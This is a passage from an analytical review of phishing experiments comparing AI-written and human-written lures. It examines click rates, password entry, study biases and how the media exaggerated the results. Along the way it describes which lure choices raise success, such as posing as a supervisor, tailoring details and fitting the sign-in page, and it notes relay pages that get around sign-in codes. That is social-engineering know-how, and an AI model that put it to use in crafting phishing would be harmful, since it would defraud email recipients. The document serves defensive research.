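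In Braunschweig, by contrast, people with the longest profiles clicked least. The two results are compatible if an email's success depends on how well its details fit the recipient. The workers in the survey supplied a few accurate facts about themselves, while the Braunschweig system had to extract facts from web pages. GPT-4o put some workers off when it guessed details they hadn't supplied. One rejected an email about lesson plans because "I don't do lesson plans", and another worked somewhere with no events team. A criminal would also have to find out who someone works with and on what, whereas the survey gave the AI that information.

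Among people who would not click, the share who would report the email fell from 37% at the lowest level of detail to 28% at the highest, while the share who would just delete it rose from 14% to 20%. If real employees behave this way, tailored phishing may give security teams less warning of an attack.

Overall, the workers said they would open the link 36.9% of the time, while Braunschweig's staff clicked on 10.4% of the AI-tailored emails they received. The workers had to read every email, had no option to ignore one and faced no consequences for clicking, all of which probably raised the survey figure. They also knew that every email was phishing, which should have lowered it. Nobody knows the net effect, so the survey is a poor guide to how often people would click at work.

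In a third study, people rated emails written for someone else. For *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (May 2026), Pourabbas Vafa, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh recruited 70 Americans online to rate how suspicious emails looked, from 1 to 5. One group saw AI lures that drew on strangers' public Instagram posts, and the other saw real phishing emails from an Anti-Phishing Working Group database. The AI lures scored 2.75 and the real phishing emails 4.44. The group that saw the AI lures also found them less suspicious than genuine business emails from the energy company Enron, which it rated 3.11.

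The gap is large, but the human-written emails were a weak comparison. The database holds phishing that people have already recognised and reported, so the most convincing emails are probably under-represented. Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues used only emails they had classified as spear phishing, but AI judges found personalisation in only 8.6% of the wider set of such emails. The study therefore mostly compares tailored AI emails with untailored human ones.

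The raters were also not the targets, so they could not tell whether an email mentioned the wrong hobby or an invented colleague, the kinds of mistake that put off the participants at Brigham Young. This favours the lure with more personal details, in this case the AI's.

### Whether judgements predict clicks

Laboratory judgements could still be useful if they ranked lures in the same order as their success in real inboxes. *Engineered Persuasion* cites the Phishing Email Suspicion Test, in which people rated 160 emails. Researchers had already sent 84 of these to a different group in a field study. The test provided initial evidence that laboratory judgements are related to real-life susceptibility. But those emails predate ChatGPT, and a test that can tell a clumsy lure from a good one may not be able to rank two good ones.

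Testing the same people in both settings would be more informative. *Phishing vulnerability compounded by older age, apolipoprotein E e4 genotype*, a 2024 study of how age and a gene linked to Alzheimer's disease affect susceptibility, did this. Each participant received two simulated phishing emails a day for 30 days and also completed a separate phishing-detection task. Using the same design with AI-written and human-written lures would show whether a click ratio from a survey can substitute for one from an inbox. Until someone tries it, surveys are better evidence about which details make an email believable than about whether AI writes better lures than people.

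### Recruits who expect an email

Experiments with recruits measure real clicks, but the people clicking have agreed to receive emails. In both 2023 and 2024, Heiding and colleagues told recruits to expect marketing emails, and revealed only afterwards that the emails were phishing and that clicks had been tracked.

People are likely to be more receptive to an email they expect, so asking for consent probably raised the click rates. The AI researched each person on the web in both studies, but 54% of recruits clicked on its emails at Harvard, five times the rate in Braunschweig. The Harvard team also used better models and chose its own recruits, so consent cannot explain the whole difference.

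One way consent could affect the ratio is by leading some recruits to click on whatever the researchers send, which would move the ratio towards 1. If two lures would get clicks from 10% and 5% of people in ordinary life, and another 20% of recruits clicked just to be helpful, the measured rates would be 30% and 25%, and the ratio would shrink from 2 to 1.2. Such clicking cannot have been very common at Harvard, because only 12% clicked on the control email. Subtracting 12 points from both the AI and the expert rates would still leave them tied.

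The sign-up form may have had more influence. Recruits had just stated their field of work and expected marketing based on it. An AI email about their own research fit that expectation better than the expert's invitation to students of all backgrounds. Any effect would have favoured the AI, so in a real inbox the expert might have won instead of tying. The experiment cannot show how large the effect was.

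In a 2025 trial that Reuters reported, AI-written emails deceived 11% of 108 older volunteers. This is evidence of how likely the volunteers were to be deceived, but not of how AI compares with human writers.

### Staff who know about the exercise

All participants in Braunschweig received a briefing a week before the first phishing email, because the university's administration and staff council required one. The briefing linked to training material and told staff to delete suspicious emails without clicking, even if they thought an email was part of the exercise. It did not say when the emails would come.

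Czybik and colleagues conclude that unwarned staff would have clicked more, and cite a Dutch experiment in support. In late 2015, Baillon, de Bruin and colleagues tested 10,929 employees of the Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs without telling them about the experiment (*Informing, simulating experience, or both*, 2019). One group got three emails about how to recognise and handle phishing, another got a simulated phishing email and an explanation that it was fake, a third got both, and a control group got neither. Everyone then received an email claiming that their mailbox was full.

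About a third of the control group clicked. The information emails reduced clicks by 7 percentage points, or roughly a fifth, and the simulated attack reduced them by 9 points, or roughly a quarter. Combining the two reduced clicks only slightly more than the simulated attack alone.

The ministry taught its staff about phishing but did not announce a test, so its result is only indirect evidence about the Braunschweig briefing. An announcement might make people more wary, but Rozema and Davis found no benefit from training at the financial technology company they studied. If the briefing prevented a fifth of clicks, the click rate without it would have been about 13% for the AI's emails and about 30% for the human researcher's.

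Baillon and colleagues tested warnings with a single generic email, so their results cannot show whether a warning protects people equally well against tailored ones. The table uses assumed percentages to show how the answer could affect the Braunschweig ratio of 1.8 between AI-tailored and generic emails.

| Clicks prevented on AI-tailored emails | Clicks prevented on generic emails | Click ratio without the briefing |
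|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 1.8 |
| 10% | 30% | 1.4 |
| 30% | 10% | 2.3 |

The second row seems more likely than the third. The human-written generic email closely followed the university's earlier exercises, and a briefing about phishing would naturally remind people of them. The 19 people who completed a questionnaire after clicking found this email less plausible than the AI's. That is too few responses to prove much, but the briefing may partly explain why AI tailoring got 2.1 times as many clicks as the familiar password warning and only 1.5 times as many as the less familiar survey invitation.

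The briefing matters much less for the comparison between the AI and the human researcher. If it prevented a fifth of the clicks on the researcher's emails, it would have had to prevent about two thirds of the clicks on the AI's for the two to be equally good at fooling unwarned staff. A difference that large is hard to believe, since both wrote tailored messages from the same invented senders.

AI seems to do better against humans the further an experiment is from a real attack. It did slightly better than novice students in a survey, matched an expert who sent the same email to every recruited participant, and did far worse than an expert who tailored each email when the targets were real inboxes at Braunschweig. But the human competition also got tougher across these experiments, so we can't attribute the pattern to the settings alone. Hoxhunt's 2025 result also breaks the pattern, because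 its AI agent beat professionals in the inboxes of well-practised users.

### Emails that skip the spam filter

The Braunschweig emails came from a server on the university's whitelist, a list of senders that the spam filter lets through. Weinz and colleagues also needed a company to approve their sender. Without such an exemption, an experiment might measure the filter more than the people behind it, but a criminal has to face both:

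click ratio per email sent = click ratio per email delivered × (share of AI emails delivered ÷ share of comparator emails delivered)

If a filter let through 90% of the AI-tailored emails but only half of the generic ones, the Braunschweig ratio of 1.8 would rise to 3.2. These delivery rates are invented, but filters probably do catch more generic phishing, so exempting the emails from filtering probably understates AI's advantage over generic email. It may overstate AI's advantage over humans who tailor their emails, because a hundred handwritten emails give a filter less of a pattern to detect than thousands of automated ones from the same few senders.

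The Harvard control email has a similar problem, because the researchers toned it down to get past spam filters. The filters might have blocked most copies of the original, so AI's advantage over a careless spammer was probably larger than the experiment suggests.

### Staff without a warning

A third of the unwarned staff in the Dutch control group clicked on a fairly ordinary lure, even though the sender's address and the web address both contained spelling mistakes. The ministry had also posted a reminder on its intranet that it would never ask for passwords. In Braunschweig, only 4.1% clicked on the human-written generic email. The experiments took place in different countries, about a decade apart, with different lures, so the briefing probably explains only a small part of this gap.

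Changing the lure can easily outweigh the effect of a warning. Among ministry staff who received both phishing emails, about 15% clicked on the first and more than 20% on the second, even though the ministry had told them on the same day that the first was fake. Without a control group, the researchers might have concluded that experience makes people more gullible.

Staff who start out unwarned may also soon find out about the test. Baillon and colleagues assigned whole teams to each group so that teammates would not tip each other off. But after the first phishing email, one division of the ministry posted an online notice that it was fake, which staff who had not received the email could also read. When the researchers left this division out, the interventions appeared more effective.

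Czybik and colleagues assigned individuals rather than teams, so people in the same office could receive different lures and compare them. A warning about the password email could have protected hundreds of colleagues who received the same text, while a warning about a tailored email would have helped fewer people. This could have raised the ratio of tailored to generic clicks. The same thing would happen in a real attack, so it is a benefit of tailoring rather than a bias in the experiment.

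No experiment can compare AI and human writers on real victims, and crime complaints rarely show which of them wrote the email.

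## Clicks, passwords and losses

Clicking a phishing link seldom harms anyone by itself, although some malicious pages can infect a computer that opens them. Most experiments comparing AI with human writers didn't measure what people did after clicking, so their implications for fraud depend on whether messages that get more clicks also get more passwords.

### Clicks that nobody made

Some recorded clicks come from software. Many organisations run security tools that open the links in incoming emails to check them, and a phishing simulation can record these checks as employees' clicks. SoSafe, which sells phishing simulations, estimates that bots make about 8% of the clicks on its platform, and well over 15% for some customers. To detect them, it puts a hidden link in each email. If something follows that link, SoSafe attributes the other clicks on that email from the same internet address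 to a bot. It began removing these clicks from its reports in March 2026 but left older results unchanged.

In the San Diego hospital experiment, Ho and colleagues discarded every click from Microsoft's network because a wrong setting may have let Microsoft's link checker visit some of the simulated phishing pages in two early months. Fortra, another security vendor, explains that employees who report a suspicious email can also be counted as victims, because the reporting tool may scan the link and register a click.

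Bots that open the same share of both lures push the click ratio slightly towards 1. If they had made 8% of the clicks in Hoxhunt's March 2025 round, spread evenly over the emails, removing them would raise the AI's ratio only from 1.24 to 1.26. False clicks caused by reporting could hide more of the difference between two lures, because people probably report the less convincing one more often.

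Other clicks come from people who are curious or suspicious and leave without typing anything. These visits account for more of the gap between clicks and harm than bots do.

### How many clickers enter a password

The largest set of figures comes from the vendor Fortra, whose *2025 Phishing Simulation Benchmark Report* covers 14 million recipients in more than 7,500 campaigns. Of these recipients, 5.42% clicked and 1.99% submitted a password, or about 37 passwords for every 100 clicks. If 8% of the clicks came from bots, there would be about 40 passwords for every 100 human clicks. Pistachio, a smaller vendor, reports a similar password rate in *The Phishing Behaviour Report 2026*, with 1.57% of users giving away their credentials in their first simulation.

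*Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) found a much higher conversion rate from clicks to dangerous actions, such as entering a password. Over 15 months, a large logistics and finance company sent eight simulated phishing emails to each of 14,733 employees. They clicked on 5.67% of the emails and took a dangerous action on 4.14%, or 73% of those clicked. That figure is too high for ordinary phishing links, because three of the eight emails had attachments, and the company could detect that someone had opened one only if they also enabled the small programs inside it. Every recorded click on those three emails was therefore also a dangerous action.

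| Recipients | Clicked | Entered a password or took another dangerous action | Second rate as a share of the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fortra, all (vendor figures) | 5.42% | 1.99% | 37% |
| Fortra, English | 4.66% | 1.91% | 41% |
| Fortra, French (France) | 7.37% | 1.42% | 19% |
| Fortra, banks | 5.21% | 0.37% | 7% |
| Lain and colleagues | 5.67% | 4.14% | 73% |
| Bethany and colleagues | 11.52% | 5.07% | 44% |

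Recipients in France clicked 58% more often than English-language recipients but gave up passwords 26% less often. However, Fortra's two rates may not cover the same people. In the gaming industry, 8.2% of recipients clicked and 16.4% submitted a form, which is impossible if everyone who submitted a form had first clicked. Perhaps only some campaigns included a form, and Fortra calculated the two rates from different totals. The overall 37% is therefore only a rough guide.

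Password entries are an imperfect measure too. Neither the company in Lain's study nor the university in Bethany and colleagues' study kept what people typed, so some of the entries may have been fake.

### A field test that counted passwords

Bethany and colleagues compared AI and human lures at three stages: opening the email, clicking the link and entering data on the page behind it. Their experiment covered 9,129 employees of a large American university, including student workers. Each received one of six emails, which told three stories:

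- a supervisor asks for information about professional development
- a university office invites staff to reserve glasses for a solar eclipse
- an unfamiliar colleague offers a remote job.

GPT-4 and a communications professional each wrote one email per story from the same prompt. The researchers lightly edited the professional's versions to match GPT-4's in sender, subject, personalisation and urgency. All six emails imitated internal senders, as if a criminal had taken over a university account, and bypassed the spam filter. The percentages below are shares of recipients, except in the last column.

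| Story and writer | Recipients | Opened | Clicked | Entered data | Clickers who entered data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor, human | 1,541 | 62.0% | 21.7% (334) | 10.6% (164) | 49% |
| Supervisor, AI | 1,490 | 61.7% | 21.3% (318) | 11.1% (165) | 52% |
| Eclipse, human | 1,591 | 36.1% | 6.7% (106) | 2.5% (40) | 38% |
| Eclipse, AI | 1,479 | 40.4% | 10.3% (153) | 4.2% (62) | 41% |
| Job offer, human | 1,520 | 54.7% | 4.5% (68) | 1.2% (18) | 26% |
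| Job offer, AI | 1,508 | 47.4% | 4.8% (73) | 0.9% (14) | 19% |
| All, human | 4,652 | 50.7% | 10.9% (508) | 4.8% (222) | 44% |
| All, AI | 4,477 | 49.8% | 12.2% (544) | 5.4% (241) | 44% |

Dividing the AI's rates by the professional's gives a ratio for each outcome. The intervals use the same formula as those for Braunschweig.

| Story | AI-to-human ratio for clicks (95% interval) | AI-to-human ratio for data entry (95% interval) |
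|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | 0.98 (0.86 to 1.13) | 1.04 (0.85 to 1.28) |
| Eclipse | 1.55 (1.22 to 1.97) | 1.67 (1.13 to 2.47) |
| Job offer | 1.08 (0.78 to 1.49) | 0.78 (0.39 to 1.57) |
| All | 1.11 (0.99 to 1.25) | 1.13 (0.94 to 1.35) |

Overall, people who clicked on the AI's messages were 1.01 times as likely to enter data as those who clicked on the professional's, with an interval of 0.88 to 1.16. The job offer is the only story in which the AI was ahead on clicks and behind on data entry. Only 14 and 18 people entered data, so chance could easily explain this.

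The AI's small overall lead comes entirely from the eclipse email. Without it, both ratios would be within 1% of 1. 12% more recipients opened the eclipse email, those who opened it were 39% more likely to click, and those who clicked were 7% more likely to enter data (1.12 × 1.39 × 1.07 ≈ 1.67). Bethany and colleagues mark the overall difference in clicks as statistically significant, but their test statistic of 1.84 is below the usual two-sided threshold of 1.96.

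Both writers had the same stories, so the experiment tests wording rather than the choice of pretext. GPT-4, a 2023 model, wrote about as well as the professional. This supports the view that AI caught up with human writers early at writing an email to a given brief, and it fits the near-tie between the generic emails in Braunschweig. But the professional was an expert in communication rather than fraud, and the edits to the human emails may have removed some of their strengths. Each writer also produced only one email per story, so the eclipse result may reflect one unusually good or bad email.

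Something other than the wording may have persuaded people to type in their details. Of the 463 employees who entered data, 34 answered a questionnaire. On a scale from 1 to 5, their average agreement that the internal address had influenced their trust was 4.77, compared with 3.43 for the email's urgency. Some had discussed professional development with their supervisor earlier that day. These answers come from a small, self-selected group, but the results also suggest that the supposed sender and the story matter a great deal. The supervisor emails got 4.6 times as many clicks per recipient as the job offers and ten times as many data entries.

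### When the click ratio misleads

A phishing email written by AI can double the clicks without doubling the stolen passwords. Suppose 10,000 people receive a phishing email, 500 click and 40% of those enter a password. An AI then writes a more intriguing email, and 1,000 people click. If the extra 500 are mostly curious and only 16% of them enter a password, the number of stolen passwords rises by 40%, from 200 to 280.

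The share of clickers who enter a password rises instead if the AI finds a story that makes the sign-in page seem natural, such as a form from the recipient's own supervisor. If clicks again doubled and that share rose to 60%, the criminal would get three times as many passwords. The last row of the table assumes that one stolen password in five gets the criminal into an account.

| | Original lure | AI lure that attracts curious visitors | AI lure that fits the sign-in page |
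|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks | 500 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Clickers who enter a password | 40% | 28% | 60% |
| Passwords | 200 | 280 | 600 |
| Accounts entered | 40 | 56 | 120 |

Real experiments show gaps like these, although not between AI and human writers. In Bethany's study, the click ratio between the supervisor emails and the job offers understated the supervisor emails' advantage in data entry by more than half. In the experiment by Lain and colleagues, employees who saw a training page after falling for a phishing email later clicked 16% more often than the control group and took 27% more dangerous actions.

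### What happens after the password

Other employees can stop an attack by reporting it. Lain and colleagues found that about 10% of reports arrived within five minutes of an email's delivery and 30% to 40% within half an hour. They estimate that if a campaign targeted 100 people at a company, 8 to 25 would report it, and the first report would very probably come within five minutes. The security team could then delete the remaining copies. Over 90 days, the email system at the university that Bethany and colleagues studied removed 40,944 phishing emails that had already been delivered.

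Reports, like warnings between colleagues, probably help less against individually tailored emails than against many copies of the same one. If clean-up prevented half the clicks on generic emails and a quarter of those on tailored ones, the Braunschweig ratio would rise from 1.8 to 2.7, though recurring sender names could reduce the advantage of tailored emails.

Sign-in codes probably stop about the same share of intruders whether an AI or a person wrote the email, so they leave the ratio between AI and human lures largely unchanged. Criminals can also get around the codes. Fortra describes fake pages that pass everything the victim types, including the code, to the real site, and callers who pretend to be the victim's bank and ask for the code.

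Oest and colleagues studied real attacks and recorded 4.8 million visitors to phishing pages over a year, excluding automated crawlers. At least 7.42% of these visitors entered their credentials and later suffered a fraudulent transaction. This is close to 7.9%, the highest of the three rates Heiding and colleagues assumed for how often a click leads to money. Their highest rate may therefore be realistic for phishing that imitates a financial company, but a university or hospital password is harder to turn into cash. The 7.42% figure also predates ChatGPT.

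An attack can be expensive even if the criminal gets no money. Bethany's university estimated that the staff time it spent on 4,192 phishing incidents over two years cost $4.8 million, or about $1,100 per incident. The seven-account takeover mentioned earlier cost $73,500. More campaigns would therefore raise costs even if the emails were no more convincing, and a successful campaign can cost far more than a typical one.

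An attacker who needs only one account to get into an organisation gains little from extra clicks once at least one success is almost certain. Suppose each delivered email has a 0.4% chance of giving the attacker an account. Emailing 50 people gives an 18% chance of at least one success, and a lure that is twice as effective raises it to 33%. If the attacker emails all 3,000 employees of an organisation, the original lure is already almost certain to succeed. The better lure would still get the attacker more accounts, possibly including more valuable ones, but it would hardly change the chance of getting in.

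### Using studies that counted only clicks

IBM, Hoxhunt, both Harvard experiments and the Braunschweig experiment measured success by clicks. SecurityWeek notes that Hoxhunt's "effectiveness" means getting the target to click, and Czybik and colleagues sent everyone who clicked straight to a training page. Weinz and colleagues recorded passwords. At the multinational, about half of those who clicked on the AI's email entered one, but the study did not isolate the effect of AI.

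When an AI and a person used similar stories, the click ratio is probably a fair estimate of the password ratio. The AI and the researcher in Braunschweig used similar stories, and their click ratio was 0.43. For the AI to match the researcher on passwords, people who clicked its links would have to be 2.3 times as likely to enter one as people who clicked the researcher's. Nothing in Bethany's results suggests a difference that large between writers.

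A small lead in clicks is less likely than a large one to carry over to passwords. Hoxhunt's agent got 24% more clicks than the red team in March 2025, but it would have collected no more passwords if its clickers were 19% less likely to enter one than the red team's. That is possible, especially because the agent and the red team could choose different stories.

The comparison between tailored and generic phishing is the hardest to convert from clicks to passwords. In Braunschweig, AI-tailored emails got 2.1 times as many clicks as the password warning. Someone who clicks on a password warning already expects to type in a password, while someone who accepts a conference invitation may wonder why it asks for one. If half of those who clicked on the warning entered a password and only a quarter of those who clicked on the invitations did, both kinds of email would collect about the same number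 of passwords per email sent. Both shares are within the range that Bethany and colleagues found across their stories. A criminal could avoid this problem by tailoring the sign-in page too, for example by asking the recipient to log in to see the conference programme.

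## Who publishes these results and how they are retold

Much of the evidence about AI phishing comes from people who benefit when it attracts attention. Training companies sell more if customers think the threat is growing. Academics can publish a striking result more easily than a dull one, and university news offices want a finding that fits in a headline. These incentives influence which results appear and which comparison gets the most emphasis, but they don't make any particular result wrong.

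The commercial link is clearest at Hoxhunt, whose *Fight AI with AI* advertises a product that sends AI-written simulated phishing to customers' staff, using "the same models that now beat human red teams". But Hoxhunt also published the two earlier rounds in which its AI lost. IBM sells security tests by human social engineers, and its result suited that business because the humans won but the AI came close enough to be worrying.

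### What IBM and Hoxhunt disclosed

| | IBM, 2023 | Hoxhunt, 2023 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Group sizes | 800 people per email | 53,127 users in 2023; 70,000 emails from the AI agent in each later round |
| Lures | One per side, with both subject lines | Four per side in 2023 |
| Results | Click rates of 14% (human) and 11% (AI) | A click rate for each side in each round |
| Changes of method | – | From ChatGPT prompts to an AI agent after 2023 |

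These figures don't show how many emails Hoxhunt's red team sent in March 2025, when the click ratio was 1.24 in the AI's favour. If the red team also sent 70,000, the 95% interval for the ratio is about 1.16 to 1.32. If it sent only 5,000, the interval is 1.02 to 1.49, and the AI's lead could be negligible. The click rates also don't show how many different stories each side used in the later rounds, or how Hoxhunt chose them.

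They also do not show whether Hoxhunt decided in advance when to stop testing and which comparison to report. A company that keeps testing can announce a result when its AI happens to be ahead. Preregistration, publicly recording the planned comparisons before collecting data, would rule this out. Academic papers can have the same weakness. Heiding and colleagues, Czybik and colleagues, and Francia and colleagues do not mention preregistration in their methods sections.

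Hoxhunt's best-known summary figure is also confusing. Hoxhunt says that AI's performance relative to humans improved by 55%, but the change from 31% worse to 24% better is 55 percentage points. The ratio of AI to human click rates rose by 79%, from 0.69 to 1.24, while the AI's own click rate fell slightly. The same table shows a 142% decline in the humans' relative performance, although a ratio of click rates cannot fall by more than 100%.

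SecurityWeek repeated the 55% and gave only relative figures for Hoxhunt's tests, so readers could not see that the AI's lead in March 2025 was about five extra clicks per 1,000 emails. Hoxhunt's *AI phishing attacks now 24% more effective than humans*, a podcast episode page, bases the lead on "50,000+" simulations. That is fewer than the agent sent in the winning round alone, and closer to the size of the 2023 test, which the AI lost.

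IBM's result also lost some detail in the retelling. VentureBeat's *IBM X-Force pits ChatGPT against humans* contrasts ChatGPT's five minutes with the human team's 16 hours. The five minutes do not seem to include the systematic experimentation IBM's team needed to arrive at its five prompts. IBM also found that employees reported ChatGPT's email as suspicious more often than the human team's, which matters if early reports help a security team stop an attack.

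SiliconANGLE (2023) adds that participants withdrew from IBM's study because the results were so remarkable. If organisations withdrew because they expected many of their staff to click, the published click rates may be too low for both emails.

### Where Microsoft's 54% comes from

A much more widely repeated claim is that people click on 54% of AI phishing emails and 12% of ordinary ones. Microsoft (2025) published it in the *Digital Defense Report*, its annual review of cyber threats, but gave no reference beside the percentages. They almost certainly come from the Harvard experiment, because they exactly match its results for fully automated and control emails. Microsoft also cites the Harvard preprint two sentences later, for the claim that AI could make phishing up to 50 times more profitable.

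If so, the comparison is based on 14 clicks among 26 people and three clicks among another 26. The 95% interval for the ratio of the two click rates runs from about 1.5 to 14. Microsoft's "standard attempts" were a single toned-down spam email about a workshop. Microsoft also left out the human experts' email, which had the same 54% click rate as the AI's.

The following spring, Microsoft's *Threat actor abuse of AI accelerates from tool to cyberattack surface* (2026) made the claim stronger, saying that "we are seeing click-through rates reach 54%" when attackers use AI. This sounds like an observation of real attacks, but the post's only reference is to Microsoft's 2025 report. The post also describes 4.5 times as many clicks as a 450% increase, when it is a 350% increase, and says the difference "changes the risk calculus for every organization".

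News outlets then turned a comparison between AI and spam into one between AI and people. PC Gamer's *People are falling for AI phishing attempts 4.5x more often* compares them with "human ones" in its full headline. It also says that most of the report's data come from Microsoft's 2025 financial year, so readers could easily think Microsoft measured the click rates itself. The news article *AI phishing scams are now more effective than manmade ones* drew on the Harvard study directly and compared the AI's 54% with 12% for "generic, manmade emails", although the AI was no more effective than the human experts in that experiment.

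Someone who reads all of these sources may think several organisations have found the same thing, and counting one experiment repeatedly can badly distort a forecast. In the earlier example, an AI win over an expert was four times as likely if AI wrote better than experts as if it did not, so one win raised the forecast from 50% to 80%. Someone who mistook four reports of that win for four independent experiments would multiply the odds by four each time and reach 99.6%.

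### A pilot with 25 people

In September 2026, local news outlets in Utah reported on the Brigham Young pilot, in which 25 volunteers said they would click on 28.0% of text messages written by GPT-4 and 21.3% of those written by students. KSL's *AI is making spear phishing scams more successful, BYU research finds* gives both percentages but does not mention the number of volunteers or that the difference was not statistically significant. If the two sources were equally convincing, chance would produce a gap at least this large in about 18% of such experiments.

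KSL also reports that AI matched or outperformed humans "in 80% of cases". Daily Herald's *Raising the alarm* (2026) attributes a nearly identical statement to Jerson Francia, the pilot's lead author. In the paper, 80% is the probability that GPT-4's messages were better at getting clicks by any margin, not the share of cases in which they did better. The same statistical model gave only a 20% chance that GPT-4 raised the odds of a click by more than half.

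Even a count of contests would have been a poor basis for the headline. Suppose someone picks one message from each source at random, and the two clicks are independent:

only GPT-4's message gets a click: 0.280 × (1 − 0.213) ≈ 22%

only the student's message gets a click: 0.213 × (1 − 0.280) ≈ 15%

In the other 63% of pairs, both messages get a click or neither does. GPT-4 would therefore match or outperform the student in 85% of pairs, but the student would do the same against GPT-4 in 78%.

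Some of the exaggeration began in the paper. In their abstract, Francia and colleagues write that GPT-4's messages were "most often perceived as more convincing", but the average ranks were 6.41 for GPT-4 and 6.58 for the students, on a scale from 1 (best) to 12. That difference was not statistically significant either. The students wrote their messages in early 2023, so the pilot was also old by the time it became news. It provides very little evidence that AI scams work better than human ones in 2026, though they may well do so.

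### Four versions of the Braunschweig result

Czybik and colleagues' study is much larger, and the retellings of it are closer to the original. They still give different figures for how much AI tailoring increases clicks:

| Figure | Source | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| "Almost triples" | Abstract of the paper | AI-tailored emails (10.0%) with all generic ones (3.9%), a ratio of 2.6 |
| 2.74 times | Body of the paper | Apparently all tailored emails, including the human researcher's, with all generic ones |
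| 2.4 times | BIFOLD's announcement | Probably AI-tailored emails (10.0%) with the human-written generic one (4.1%) |
| "Three times as effective" | Subtitle of the same announcement | AI-tailored emails with generic ones |

The paper also gives a figure of 2.4, but for the human researcher's lead over the AI. BIFOLD gives no number for that lead and says only that human-crafted attacks "still achieve the highest success rates". BIFOLD's opening example is an email that seems to come from a colleague, but the senders in the experiment all posed as outsiders.

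Fame Systems' *AI Spear Phishing Tested* (2026) has "Triples the Click Rate" in its headline and "nearly triples" in its text. Phishing Tackle, which sells phishing training, also wrote that clicks nearly tripled. When Czybik and colleagues summarise their costs, they apply the 2.74 ratio to "users with public information", although the comparison behind it includes thousands of people without any. Among people with public information, the ratio was about 1.8.

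### Why significant results from small experiments exaggerate

Selective publication can mislead even when every published figure is correct. If researchers publish only statistically significant differences, readers see the experiments in which chance made the difference look large.

Consider an experiment with 25 people per group and click rates near 50%, about the size of the Harvard one. The smallest significant gap is roughly:

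1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5/25 + 0.5 × 0.5/25) ≈ 0.28

So a difference in click rates must be at least 28 percentage points to be significant, for instance 16 clicks against 9. If the true gap is 5 points, any significant result will overstate it at least fivefold. The table shows what would happen over many such experiments.

| True gap | Experiments with a significant result | Average gap among those experiments |
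|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 8% | 32 points |
| 10 points | 13% | 33 points |
| 20 points | 33% | 35 points |
| 40 points | 86% | 43 points |

With a true gap of 5 points, about one in six of the significant results would also favour the wrong writer.

In the Harvard study, the gap between AI and the control email was 42 percentage points. Selective publication would have exaggerated the gap only a little if the true figure is about that large. It could have exaggerated the gap a lot if the true figure is 10 points, but chance would then rarely produce a gap as wide as 42.

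A preference for publishing significant results cannot explain the tie between the AI and the expert, because a tie is not a significant result. But small experiments easily produce apparent ties. If the expert were really 20 points better than the AI, two thirds of experiments this size would still show no significant difference.

Large groups protect against this kind of exaggeration, but a company could still run several tests and publish only the most striking result. In the earlier example, the AI and the human are equally skilled, and each writes a story that gets clicks from either 7% or 15% of recipients. The AI gets more than twice as many clicks as the human in a quarter of tests. A company that ran four tests would have a 68% chance of at least one such result (1 − 0.75⁴), however many people received the emails. There is no sign that Hoxhunt or IBM selected results this way, but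 a single published test cannot rule it out.

### Evidence from nudges

Researchers have measured this kind of inflation in a related field, the study of nudges, which are small changes in how an organisation presents a choice, such as rewording a reminder letter. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) compared nudge experiments in academic journals with the complete records of two American units that run such trials for governments, which included the trials with disappointing results.

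Nudges raised the share of people who did what the organisation wanted by an average of 8.7 percentage points in the journals and 1.4 points in the complete records. DellaVigna and Linos attributed about 70% of this difference to selective publication, made worse by small samples, and most of the rest to differences between the nudges.

Shrinking every phishing result by the same factor would be a mistake. It would cut the Harvard gap between AI and the control from 42 points to about 7, well below its 95% interval of 20 to 65. Selection for publication and coverage also works differently when both outcomes are interesting. A reminder letter that changed nothing interests few readers, but IBM got plenty of coverage for a test that its AI lost, and Heiding and colleagues published a tie in a journal. The field experiments by Bethany's and Czybik's teams had thousands of participants, so chance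 exaggerates their main results much less.

The comparison still gives good reason to distrust a large effect from a small phishing experiment until a bigger one confirms it. Among people with public information about them, AI-tailored emails in Braunschweig beat generic ones by 4.5 percentage points, about a tenth of the Harvard gap. Some of this difference must come from differences in the recipients and models, and from the much lower overall click rates in Braunschweig. Training companies could provide a better test by releasing the results of every comparison they have run between AI and human lures, including unpublished ones.

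### Reasons the danger may be understated

Ethics and privacy rules, by contrast, push down the success rates that published studies report. Under these rules, the Braunschweig team warned staff, avoided commercial AI services and checked every email before sending it. A criminal could use a better model, pose as a real colleague and threaten people with losing their jobs.

Capable attackers also have far more opportunity to experiment than academics do, and no reason to publish. According to Microsoft, the criminal subscription service Tycoon2FA generated tens of millions of phishing emails each month before Microsoft and Europol disrupted it in early 2026. Operators of such a service could compare thousands of lures on real victims. Published experiments may therefore miss the most effective uses of AI, although they would also miss criminals' failed attempts to use it.

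Security companies don't always gain from alarm. In SecureWorld's *'Cloudy with a Chance of Skynet' Defines 2025 Email Security*, Hoxhunt's chief executive, Mika Aalto, criticises "alarmist messaging around AI threats" and advises companies to train staff against common tricks instead of exotic ones. Hoxhunt sells such training, so this advice also suits its business.

Caution about misuse also makes results harder to check. Heiding and colleagues withheld the final prompt behind their AI emails, and Czybik and colleagues share their code only with official security institutions and academic collaborators, after an ethics review. These restrictions are reasonable, but they make it hard for outsiders to repeat either experiment with a newer model and measure how much AI phishing has improved.

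## Whether success at phishing predicts success at persuasion

Even a flawless phishing experiment would measure only how well AI phishes. Anyone who uses one to forecast whether AI will change votes or win a lonely person's trust assumes that skill at phishing carries over to other kinds of persuasion, as Heiding and colleagues did in 2024. Researchers have since tested AI directly at several of those other kinds, mostly with far more people than took part in the Harvard phishing experiment.

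### How the two tasks differ

A professor who gets a fake invitation to speak at a conference probably already likes speaking at conferences, so the email only has to look genuine for the few seconds it takes to click. It doesn't have to create the wish to speak or overcome an objection. Even if the professor becomes suspicious an hour later, the attacker may already have a password.

Persuading the same professor to support a tax they oppose is a different task, because the professor has reasons for disagreeing and knows that the other person is arguing for something. If the aim is to win a vote, the new opinion also has to last until election day. But a persuader in a conversation can answer objections and try another argument, while someone sending a phishing email usually gets one attempt.

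Phishing may also succeed mostly because of the false identity and context. In the experiment by Bethany and colleagues, posing as the recipient's supervisor mattered far more than whether GPT-4 or a professional wrote the email. A stranger arguing about tax policy can't rely on a supervisor's authority, so the quality of the arguments may matter more.

Phishing and persuasion still both require guessing what the other person cares about and writing something that person finds credible. If these skills determine success at both tasks, a model that improves at one should improve at the other.

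### AI against human persuaders

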